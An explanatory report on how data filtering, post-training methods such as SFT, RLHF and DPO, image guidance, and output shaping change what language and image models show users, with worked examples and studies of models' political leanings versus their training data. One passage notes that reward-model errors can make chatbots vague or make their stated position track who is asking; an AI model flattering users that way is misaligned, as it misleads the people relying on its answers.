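# How post-training and output shaping change what language and image models show users, compared with their training data

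## How a model gets from training data to what a user sees

Language models write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and image generators turn written descriptions into pictures. Both first learn to imitate a very large collection of existing text or images, much of it from the web. Developers then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and produce results people like. They also add instructions and filters before releasing the models to the public.

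When a chatbot favors one side of a tax debate, or an image generator draws nearly every nurse as a woman, the cause could be the web pages in the training data, how the developer selected them, later training, or a recently added line of instructions.

### Collecting and filtering the data

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European Union law requires, lists the sources of the model's training data: Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, some users' conversations with products such as ChatGPT, work by hired professionals, and synthetic data (text or images produced by other models). The data include more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than a billion images. OpenAI filtered the data for quality and safety but discloses little about how.

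The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models, so its choices are visible. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed sites on a blocklist for spam and adult content, then documents that were too short, too long or too repetitive, then any that a language detector did not identify as English. After they also removed duplicates, 9.7 billion documents remained, less than 4 percent of the original number.

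The next steps bear more directly on opinion. The team sorted the documents into 24 topics, one of them politics, and used an automatic classifier to score each document for quality. The classifier had learned from examples of good text (explanations, instructions with answers, and conversations with chatbots) and bad text (a sample of the ordinary web). "Quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful answer, so a patient article about tax presumably outscores a rant about tax, whichever side either is on. The team then included the best documents in the training data several times. In one illustration that Ettinger and colleagues give, the bottom 40 percent of the documents are left out and the top 5 percent appear seven times.

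To set the share of each topic, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and picked the mixture that was predicted to give the best test scores. That mixture gave much more weight to science and software. Any effect on the balance of political opinion was a side effect of this choice.

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, so its developer has to choose captions as well as pictures. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on an image generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes filtering out duplicates, sexual content, captions that do not match their pictures and, later on, pictures that an automatic scorer rates as unattractive. The developers of the generator in *Lens* (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write a new caption for each of about 800 million images. GPT-4.1 and the developers' instructions to it therefore determined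 whether the caption for a given picture said "nurse" or "woman".

The developer makes nearly all of these choices. Website owners have limited power to keep their content out of the data, since they can try to block crawlers. No model exists at this stage, so only the data can be changed.

### First training

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

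For text, the task is to predict the next token. The training software feeds in a passage, say "A higher top rate of income tax would", and the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the training text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, a model that has had only its first, large-scale training. Its learned distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to possible outputs for a given prompt.

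Many image generators learn by removing noise. During training, software adds random specks to a picture until little of it is left, and the model learns to recover the picture using its caption. The trained model can then start from pure noise and a user's description, and remove the noise step by step until a new picture forms.

In both cases the developer picks the data and the task, and the calculation sets all the weights. Filtering and repetition make the data differ from the web they came from, so it matters whether "training data" means the pages a developer collected or the final mixture with its repeats. The model also learns imperfectly from the data and isn't a copy of them. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion weights and trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, over 800 tokens for every weight. It cannot store all that text word for word, so it has to rely on patterns, and it tends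 to learn common views more reliably than rare ones.

A base model's output also depends on the prompt. The model has no single position on income tax, for example. It will probably continue the heading of a trade union newsletter with an argument for the higher rate, and a column from a business newspaper with an argument against it. A question about the base model's view therefore only makes sense for a specified prompt.

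Developers also do much to prepare some base models for their later use before post-training begins. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as a phase between pre-training and post-training that uses more specialized data, often including instructions. For Olmo 3, this phase covered 100 billion tokens, about 6 percent of them from instruction datasets. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes improvements in alignment (how far a model behaves as intended) partly to the composition of the pre-training data. A researcher who compares a base model with its finished version will miss the effects of this earlier work.

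### Post-training

A base model may well answer a question, but it may also add more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The term covers all later training of the weights that shapes how a model responds.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer assembles example prompts, each with a response to imitate, and trains the model to predict those responses token by token. The responses may come from hired experts or another model, and they set the tone, the length and the way of handling sensitive subjects. If the examples on politics all present two sides, the model will probably do the same when asked about a tax that no example mentioned.

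Preference optimization needs only comparisons, in which a rater marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Training then makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. Some methods use a reward model, a separate model that learns from such comparisons to predict which outputs people would rate higher. The reward model can then score any number of new responses without a person reading them. Other methods train on the pairs directly.

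Developers can collect preferences between responses with or without human raters. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the testing and safety document released with the models), Anthropic pays workers to choose between responses and aims post-training at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the rejected responses from a weaker model than the preferred ones, so they could use the source of a response in place of a rater's judgment.

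Image generators go through the same two kinds of training. The Qwen Team fine-tuned on pictures that people had chosen for their appearance, then used human ratings to build separate reward models for beauty, the match between picture and prompt, and portraits. The portrait model covers anatomy, facial proportions, skin and hair. Raters' taste in faces could enter the generator this way without anyone writing it down.

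Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model tries out responses, and training strengthens the ones that score well. This affects opinions less directly, since no checker can mark a view on income tax right or wrong. The stages and their order also vary between models. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), Olmo 2 went through preference optimization before its final reinforcement learning, the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning first, and one version of Olmo 3 skipped SFT.

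Post-training uses much less data than the initial training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the initial training data for SmolLM3, a small open language model, at about 32 terabytes of text, roughly 200 times the 150 or so gigabytes used in its post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a post-training set modeled on Olmo 3's, with 2.1 million example responses and 150,000 preference pairs. The smaller dataset can still have a large influence, because its examples mostly show one assistant answering in one manner, while web text comes in many different voices.

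### Output shaping

Once post-training ends, the developer can leave the weights alone and still change what users see. The general name for this is output shaping.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one, which among other things encourages Claude to discuss topics factually and objectively. Updates to these instructions do not apply to the API, which programmers use to connect other software to Claude, so a test through the API can miss part of what app users see. A new system prompt takes effect immediately and requires no new training. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, changed Grok's instructions to have it assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

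Prompt revision is the automatic rewriting of a user's image request by a language model before the image generator receives it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* uses "prompt transformation" and "prompt revision" for the same behavior. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for programmers says that the chat model will revise their prompt and explains where to find the new wording. Google discloses less with its Imagen models. Its *Use prompt rewriter* says that rewriting is on by default for several versions, but that Google returns the new text only if the original had fewer than 30 words.

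The Qwen Team describes how it trained such a rewriter. The developers took detailed image descriptions, removed details such as lighting, texture and background to get the kind of short request that users type, and trained a language model to restore the detail. They then trained it further on the quality of the resulting pictures, keeping the image generator's weights frozen throughout. If a user asks for "a nurse" and the rewriter adds an age and a sex, it changes the picture without any change to the image generator.

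Filtering is the last stage, though some filters run before a request reaches the model. OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* describes refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that checked prompts, and blocklists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before a request reaches the image model, a monitor on the text and images going in, and another check on the finished picture before the user sees it. Such filters remove some of a model's output without changing the model itself. Text models can be filtered in the same way. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable blocks tasks in certain high-risk fields, and Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

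### The world, the data, the model and the product

People who say that a chatbot "reflects society" or "reflects its training data" tend to run together five different things. For the income tax question they are:

- the world: what people think of a higher top rate, and what it would do to revenue;
- the training data: what the documents in the final mixture contain about it, repeats included;
- the base model's learned distribution: how probable it makes each continuation of a given prompt;
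- the post-trained model's distribution: the same probabilities after SFT, preference optimization and any other later training;
- the output of the deployed product: what reaches the screen after system prompt, prompt revision and filters.

Each stage can differ from the one before it for its own reasons. For instance, people who write about tax online are not a cross-section of the public, and that difference exists before any developer does anything. Outsiders can examine the data and weights of an open model like Olmo 3. With a closed model, they can usually examine only the product, and a slant in the product could have entered at any stage.

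Distinguishing these stages helps developers because the fix for a failure depends on its cause. The Qwen Team automatically sorts its image generator's failures by cause. It adds data when the model was trained on too few similar examples, adjusts the rewards when reinforcement learning fell short, and improves the prompt rewriter when the model was capable but the prompt was poor.

### What to compare an output with

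Calling an answer slanted means comparing it with a reference point, and people use at least five. Comparison with the training data shows whether the model has departed from its material. Comparison with population statistics, such as survey results or the actual share of men among nurses, shows whether the answer matches a particular public, but someone has to specify the country and year. An even split gives opposing sides equal weight, regardless of their support or merits. Expert consensus works best for the factual part of a question. For example, economists can estimate how much a tax would raise, but they have no special authority on whether it is fair. The fifth reference point is the developer's stated aim, which may be neutrality, whether or not anyone can achieve it.

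Suppose someone asks a chatbot a hundred times whether the government should raise the top rate of income tax. All the figures below are invented.

| | In favor | Against | No side taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's replies | 58 | 32 | 10 |
| Training data (%) | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| National survey (%) | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Even split (%) | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Survey of economists (%) | 80 | 10 | 10 |
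| Developer's stated aim (%) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

This chatbot's replies match its training data almost exactly. They favour the tax much more than the public does, but less than the economists do. The developer wants every reply to set out both cases and recommend neither, and 90 out of 100 replies fail to do so. If the developer retrains the chatbot so that every reply meets this aim, the replies will no longer resemble the training data or the views of the public or the economists. Someone who judges the chatbot by the developer's aim will say that the retraining removed a bias, while someone who judges it by the survey may say that it hid what most people think.

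### Shift and narrowing

Post-training can shift a model's average answer or narrow the range of its answers. Suppose a base model answers a question about a tax many times, and its replies cover a scale from minus two (strongly against) to plus two (strongly in favor), with an average of plus one half. If post-training moves the average to minus one half and the replies still spread widely, the model's position has shifted. If the average stays at plus one half but every reply is now close to it, the range has narrowed, and the replies strongly for or against the tax have disappeared. Detecting this narrowing requires comparing many replies, so a user who gets only one cannot tell that it has happened.

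A shift in a model's average answer and a narrowing of its range of answers often occur together, and a yes-or-no question cannot separate them. Suppose a model asked whether it supports a tax says yes 60 times in 100, and training then makes it always give its most common answer. It now says yes every time, so the range has shrunk to one answer and the average has moved by 40 points, though nobody taught the model anything in favor of the tax. A study that reports only the share of yes answers would record a large move towards yes. To tell a shift from a narrowing, researchers need repeated replies and a scale with more than two positions.

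## What the training mathematics predicts

Post-training can both shift and narrow a model's output, and the mathematics of the training methods predicts when each should happen. Every method has an objective, which is a quantity that training is designed to maximize or minimize. For the main methods, we can calculate what a model would do if training reached the best value exactly. Real training rarely gets that far, but the calculation shows the direction in which each method pushes the model.

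### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT trains the model to minimize cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each example response. Less probable responses add more to this average.

Suppose a developer writes 100 example answers to the question of whether the government should raise the top rate of income tax. Eighty set out both sides and 20 support the rise. For simplicity, these are the only two possible answers, and the figures here and in later examples are invented. A model that gives each answer a 50 percent chance has a cross-entropy of 0.69. A model that sets out both sides 99 percent of the time does worse, at 0.93, because it gives the answer in the other 20 examples only a 1 percent chance. The lowest possible value is 0.50, and only a model that matches the 80–20 split in the examples reaches it.

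The same holds for any set of examples. Cross-entropy equals a fixed amount, which depends only on the examples, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the examples and the model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(a ‖ b) = the sum, over every answer y, of a(y) × log(a(y) / b(y))

The KL divergence between the distribution of example responses and the model's own distribution is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so SFT, which minimizes it, pulls the model towards the distribution of the examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that putting the example distribution first in this divergence penalizes a model for giving too little probability to anything in the examples, which encourages the model to cover all of them.

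SFT on varied examples should therefore keep answers varied. If it narrows them, probably either the examples are all alike or the model has trained on them long enough to memorize them. The formula predicts nothing for questions that no example covers, where the result depends on how the model generalizes.

### Preference optimization

Preference optimization starts from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced, and a reward r(y) for each answer y. The standard objective, which training makes as large as possible, is

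average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The average is over the answers the model gives, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. A large β penalizes the model heavily for moving away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what the reference model writes, and the penalty preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the penalty, the best model gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if the rewards capture people's preferences perfectly.

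With the penalty, the best model has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few steps. Write the objective as a sum over all answers:

sum of model(y) × [r(y) − β × log(model(y) / ref(y))]

Dividing by −β turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the terms in the brackets combine into a single logarithm:

sum of model(y) × log(model(y) / [ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)])

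This would be a KL divergence if the quantities ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) added up to 1. They usually don't, so call their total Z and divide each of them by it:

target(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimize is now KL(model ‖ target) − log Z. Z does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence is smallest when the model matches the target. So the best model is the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

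Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the target is the updated belief. On this reading, preference optimization revises what the model learned earlier. The reading also separates two ways a developer can fail, which are defining the wrong target and failing to reach the right one.

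Suppose the reference model supports the tax rise in 50 percent of its answers, opposes it in 30 percent and gives a balanced answer in 20 percent. Balanced answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. At β = 0.5, the 20 for balanced answers is multiplied by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and becomes about 148, while the 50 and the 30 stay the same. Dividing each number by the new total of about 228 gives the second row below.

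| | Supports (%) | Opposes (%) | Balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| β = 0.5 | 22 | 13 | 65 |
| β = 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 93 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.98 |

At β = 0.5, a model that gave only balanced answers would receive the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of about 0.80. Its score would be about 0.20, no better than the unchanged reference model's. The model that gives balanced answers 65 percent of the time scores 0.41.

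### Small preferences and missing answers

A reward of 1 for one kind of answer and 0 for the rest looks like a strict rule, but it can come from quite mild preferences. Developers usually convert ratings into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance that raters choose one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

chance of choosing a over b = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

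A gap of 1 means that raters choose the balanced answer about 73 percent of the time, yet at β = 0.1 the best model will give a balanced answer 9,998 times out of 10,000. Training also amplifies weaker preferences. If raters split 55–45 between two answers that the reference model gives equally often, the best model splits them 88–12 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.05.

The reason is that the formula turns differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that loss of variety is often the correct solution of the objective, whichever algorithm the developer uses to reach it. The term for the extreme case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) is preference collapse. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback,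 is the usual name for training with a reward model based on human ratings.)

GX-Chen and colleagues also show that two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. Before rounding, answers supporting the tax rise therefore outnumber those opposing it by five to three in every row of the table, even at β = 0.1, where few of either remain. Lowering β further would make both rarer without changing that ratio.

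Preference optimization cannot create an answer that the reference model never gives, because that answer has a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any reward is still zero. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the best model.

Language models give nearly any text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is a matter of degree. If one in a million of the reference model's answers proposes replacing income tax with a land tax, a reward of 1 for that proposal at β = 0.05 would in theory raise its share to more than 99 percent. But when training scores the model's own answers, the proposal may never appear among them, and then it can't be rewarded. SFT does not have this problem, because the developer can write the missing answer into the examples.

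### Direct preference optimization

Developers who use a reward model usually optimize the objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization). Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

They begin by solving the formula for the best model for the reward:

r(y) = β × log(target(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z

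Z is a sum over every possible answer, so it is very expensive to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, and β × log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. What remains is

chance of choosing a over b = σ(β × log(target(a) / ref(a)) − β × log(target(b) / ref(b)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Every quantity on the right now comes from a language model. DPO puts the model in training in place of the target and adjusts its weights until the formula fits the ratings as well as possible.

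The two routes agree in the tax example. At β = 0.5, the best model raised balanced answers from 20 to 65 percent and cut supportive ones from 50 to 22 percent. Putting these numbers into the last formula gives σ(1), or about 73 percent, the rate at which raters chose balanced answers.

For each rated pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a larger adjustment when the model has the order wrong. Because only the relative change counts, the fit can improve while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls proportionally more. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater compared. PPO and DPO can therefore produce different models even though they share an optimum in theory, and only training experiments can show how far each one moves a model's positions.

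### Raters' preference for familiar text

So far the narrowing has come from rewards that favor one position. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that answers would narrow even if raters had no view on the positions at all. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting slant in ratings typicality bias, and use a base model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is. In their model,

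r(y) = true quality of y + α × log ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. (They treat the base model as the reference model.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives

target(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, and raising probabilities to such a power makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Take the 50, 30 and 20 percent from before, treat each position as a single answer, and suppose all three are equally good. With α equal to β the exponent is 2, and the shares become 66, 24 and 11 percent. With an exponent of 5 they become 92, 7 and 1.

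The exponent applies to individual texts, so it can favor a position that is usually worded the same way. Suppose a model supports the tax rise half the time, always with the same sentence, and opposes it half the time in ten equally common wordings. An exponent of 2 raises support to 91 percent and lowers opposition to 9 percent, even though no rater favored the tax.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response that a base model found more probable tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Going from one standard deviation below average to one above in relative typicality raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.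 In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

This is decent evidence that ratings correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence that raters reward familiarity for its own sake. Raters may instead be rewarding clarity, which can differ between equally correct answers and may also make text more probable under a base model. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the four other datasets, so that result does not come directly from human psychology. The estimate of α also can't be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log probability per token, while the formula needs the log probability of the whole answer. The size of the effect on a finished model remains uncertain.

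### Guidance in image generators

Image generators have another source of narrowing, which requires no ratings. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a method that makes pictures match their prompts more closely. During training, the software sometimes deletes the caption, so the same network learns to remove noise both with a caption and without one. When a user asks for a picture, the network makes both estimates at every step. The software then moves from the estimate without the caption past the one with it, by an amount that depends on a guidance weight, w.

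If this worked ideally, the generator would draw pictures in proportion to

p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w)

where p(x|c) is the probability of picture x given caption c, and p(x) is its probability with no caption. (Ho and Salimans use a weight that is smaller by one, so w = 3 here is 2 in their notation.) At w = 1 the second factor disappears and guidance has no effect. Above 1, it favors pictures that the caption makes more likely than they would otherwise be.

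Suppose that women make up 50 percent of the people a generator draws without a caption and 25 percent of those it draws for "engineer", and that the pictures differ in no other way. At w = 3, the weight is 0.25³ × 0.5⁻² = 0.0625 for women and 0.75³ × 0.5⁻² = 1.6875 for men. Women's share is then 0.0625 / 1.75, or about 3.6 percent.

Guidance enlarges the difference that the caption makes, so it does not always enlarge the majority. If women were also 25 percent of the people drawn without a caption, their share of engineers would stay at 25 percent. If they were only 10 percent without a caption, guidance would raise their share of engineers to 75 percent. To predict the direction of any bias amplification, a researcher therefore needs to know what the generator draws without a caption.

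Real generators only approximate the formula. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved this with an example in which each "picture" is a single number. At w = 3, the formula predicts a variance (a measure of spread) of 0.5. A standard sampler that adds noise at each step gives 0.39, and one that adds none gives 0.25, so both narrow the output more than the formula predicts. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact distribution for samplers that add no noise. This distribution is the formula multiplied by a correction that makes a picture less likely if the estimates with and without the caption disagreed strongly while the sampler was producing it.

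The formula can probably also overstate the loss of rarer types. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how guidance draws pictures towards the most common types, though some starting noise still leads to rarer types however strong the guidance is. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) also reports that guidance concentrates the pictures without eliminating every distinct type. Some pictures of engineers might therefore still show women at guidance weights where the formula predicts almost none.

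Developers accept the loss of variety because Ho and Salimans' guidance method improves the pictures. Bradley and Nakkiran write that pictures made without guidance tend to be incoherent and to stray from the prompt, and that almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models use it.

### From the ideal model to a real one

The formula for the best language model assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on ratings of cooking advice can also change its answers about tax.

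This weight sharing can also cause narrowing that the formula does not predict. When correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the target keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, however small β is. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model may be unable to match that target. If it can't and β is small, avoiding wrong answers counts for far more than staying close to the reference, and the model can avoid them by repeating a few safe answers.

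Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often has about the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Stopping early limits change much as a larger β would, so a developer who sets β at 0.1 in the tax example may well end up with a model far short of 99.98 percent balanced.

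Errors in the reward model have the opposite effect, because training amplifies them along with real preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces excessive rewards for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user to patterns in the reward models' training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias towards longer answers. On a contested question, a reward model that overrates vagueness could make a chatbot evasive even if its raters wanted clear answers, and one that overrates agreement could make the chatbot's position depend on who is asking.

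The raters also introduce slant. Korbak and colleagues note that most RLHF studies had recruited raters only in the United States, or in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that raters in two well-known projects agreed with each other only 68 and 72 percent of the time. A single reward has to average over such disagreements, and a different group of raters could produce a different average.

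The mathematics also works the same way whichever position is rewarded. With the same reference model and β = 0.5, moving the reward of 1 from balance to support for the tax rise would produce a model that supports it in 88 percent of answers, while moving it to opposition would produce one that opposes it in 76 percent.

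## Comparing language models with the text they were trained on

Researchers who have a model's training data can measure how closely the model's positions resemble those in the data. They estimate how often the documents support or oppose a policy, ask the model about that policy many times, and compare the results. But most developers keep their data private. *OLMo* (2024), which describes the first of the Allen Institute's open models, notes that even developers who released a model's weights often withheld the data, which made it hard to study how data affect a model. The institute therefore published its own training text, a corpus called Dolma. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it also released thousands of copies of Olmo 2 saved during training.

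### Adding partisan text

In an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on new text, without using the original training data. They used six collections of text, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection from news sites and another three from the discussion site Reddit. They then tested the models on the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives an economic and a social score, each between −10 and 10.

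Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. Left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest shift, taking RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (somewhat conservative) to −3.03 (somewhat liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, compared with 0.64 for news text. Training on more text for longer did not push the model to either extreme.

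The versions of each model differed only in the added text, so this is good evidence that text can shift a model's politics. It doesn't explain RoBERTa's original score of 2.97. Feng and colleagues suggested that older models scored as more socially conservative because books made up more of their training data, but they did not test this.

### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S, et al., 2025) compares models with both the public and open corpora. It uses a survey in which at least 1,500 Americans gave their view on each of 32 US Supreme Court decisions. In one case, the court ruled that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 54 percent of respondents agreed, including 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats.

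The team asked eight post-trained models the same questions, 30 times each, and required them to choose between two answers. They also searched five corpora for documents containing keywords from each case. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored each document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly supportive).

Across the 32 cases, the two Olmo models' answers correlated with Dolma, their pre-training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Neither model's answers correlated significantly with those of the public, Democrats or Republicans. Xu and colleagues used the Williams test, which checks whether one correlation is reliably larger than another when both involve the same model, and confirmed that the Olmo models matched the corpus better than they matched any group of respondents.

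But the same was true of GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with each of three corpora, Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, whether or not the models had trained on them. The three corpora lean in similar ways, so a model that resembles one will probably resemble the others. The result links the models to English web text in general, and only weakly to their own training data.

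The comparison with the public is also less clear for some models. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, the closest publicly available match to its training data, and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could be noise. The same model also scored the documents, and its scores matched a human annotator's imperfectly (rank correlation 0.68), so any slant of its own could affect both sides of the comparison.

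Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data, but only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the SFT data and only 10 had any in the preference data.

### Eight policy issues

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) covered broader issues and more stages of training. Its 2026 revision examines Olmo 3 at each stage, along with Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers chose these three model families because their training data do not overlap.

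They drew about 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main pre-training corpus, and 200,000 from each of the other datasets, except for the DPO data, which they used in full. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The models' instructions defined left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative, so the center is that of American politics.

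| Dataset | Used for | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pre-training | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pre-training | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pre-training | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| DPO data | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

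On average, 5.4 percent of the documents in the first four datasets were political, compared with 2.46 percent in the two post-training datasets. The political documents in the post-training datasets, however, leaned further left.

The classifier missed some political documents and labeled some neutral ones as political. On news articles that people had labeled, it found 59 percent of the left-leaning ones and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. On a set of web documents from Dolma, it found 81 and 89 percent, respectively. If it missed documents at these rates throughout, the true ratio for Dolma 3 would be between 1.9 and 2.3. About 95 percent of the documents are neutral, so if the classifier gave a political label to just 2 percent of those, the errors would make up over a third of the political documents in the pre-training data.

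Ceron and colleagues also found that left-leaning news outlets supplied 1.09 percent of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20 percent. Their list of the 94 most visited American news outlets had 74 that leaned left and 20 that leaned right, which means much of the gap already existed in the news industry before the corpus was built.

The ratio of 6.28 in the SFT data also needs careful interpretation, because it may partly reflect how the classifier treats a refusal to stereotype people. Common topics among the political documents in that data have keywords such as "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", which suggests that many of the documents are examples of an assistant handling an offensive request.

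To find the models' own positions, the team used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Each statement had six wordings: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. The team put each wording into 12 prompt formats, making 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers to each, or 2,160 answers per statement. Including reversed wordings helps because if a model agrees with everything, its answers to a statement and its negation cancel out.

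Each model's answers determined its stance score, from −1 (always opposes) to 1 (always supports), on eight issues: social welfare, environmental protection, open foreign policy, liberal society (civil rights and equality), law and order, free-market economics, budget restraint and restrictions on migration. GPT-5.4 mini labeled the political documents in the training data as supporting, opposing or neutral on each issue. The data's score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In a test on 200 documents, the labeler's precision (the share of its labels that were correct) averaged 78 percent, but only 69 percent for law and order.

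For Olmo 3, the correlation between data and model across the eight issues ranged from 0.91 for the base model and its midtraining data to 0.96 for the SFT version and the SFT data. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

### What the correlation can show

These correlations are high, but they are based on only eight issues. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.62 to 0.99 for Olmo 3's base model and Dolma 3, and 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2. The rise from 0.91 to 0.96 between Olmo 3's base model and its SFT version is well within this uncertainty.

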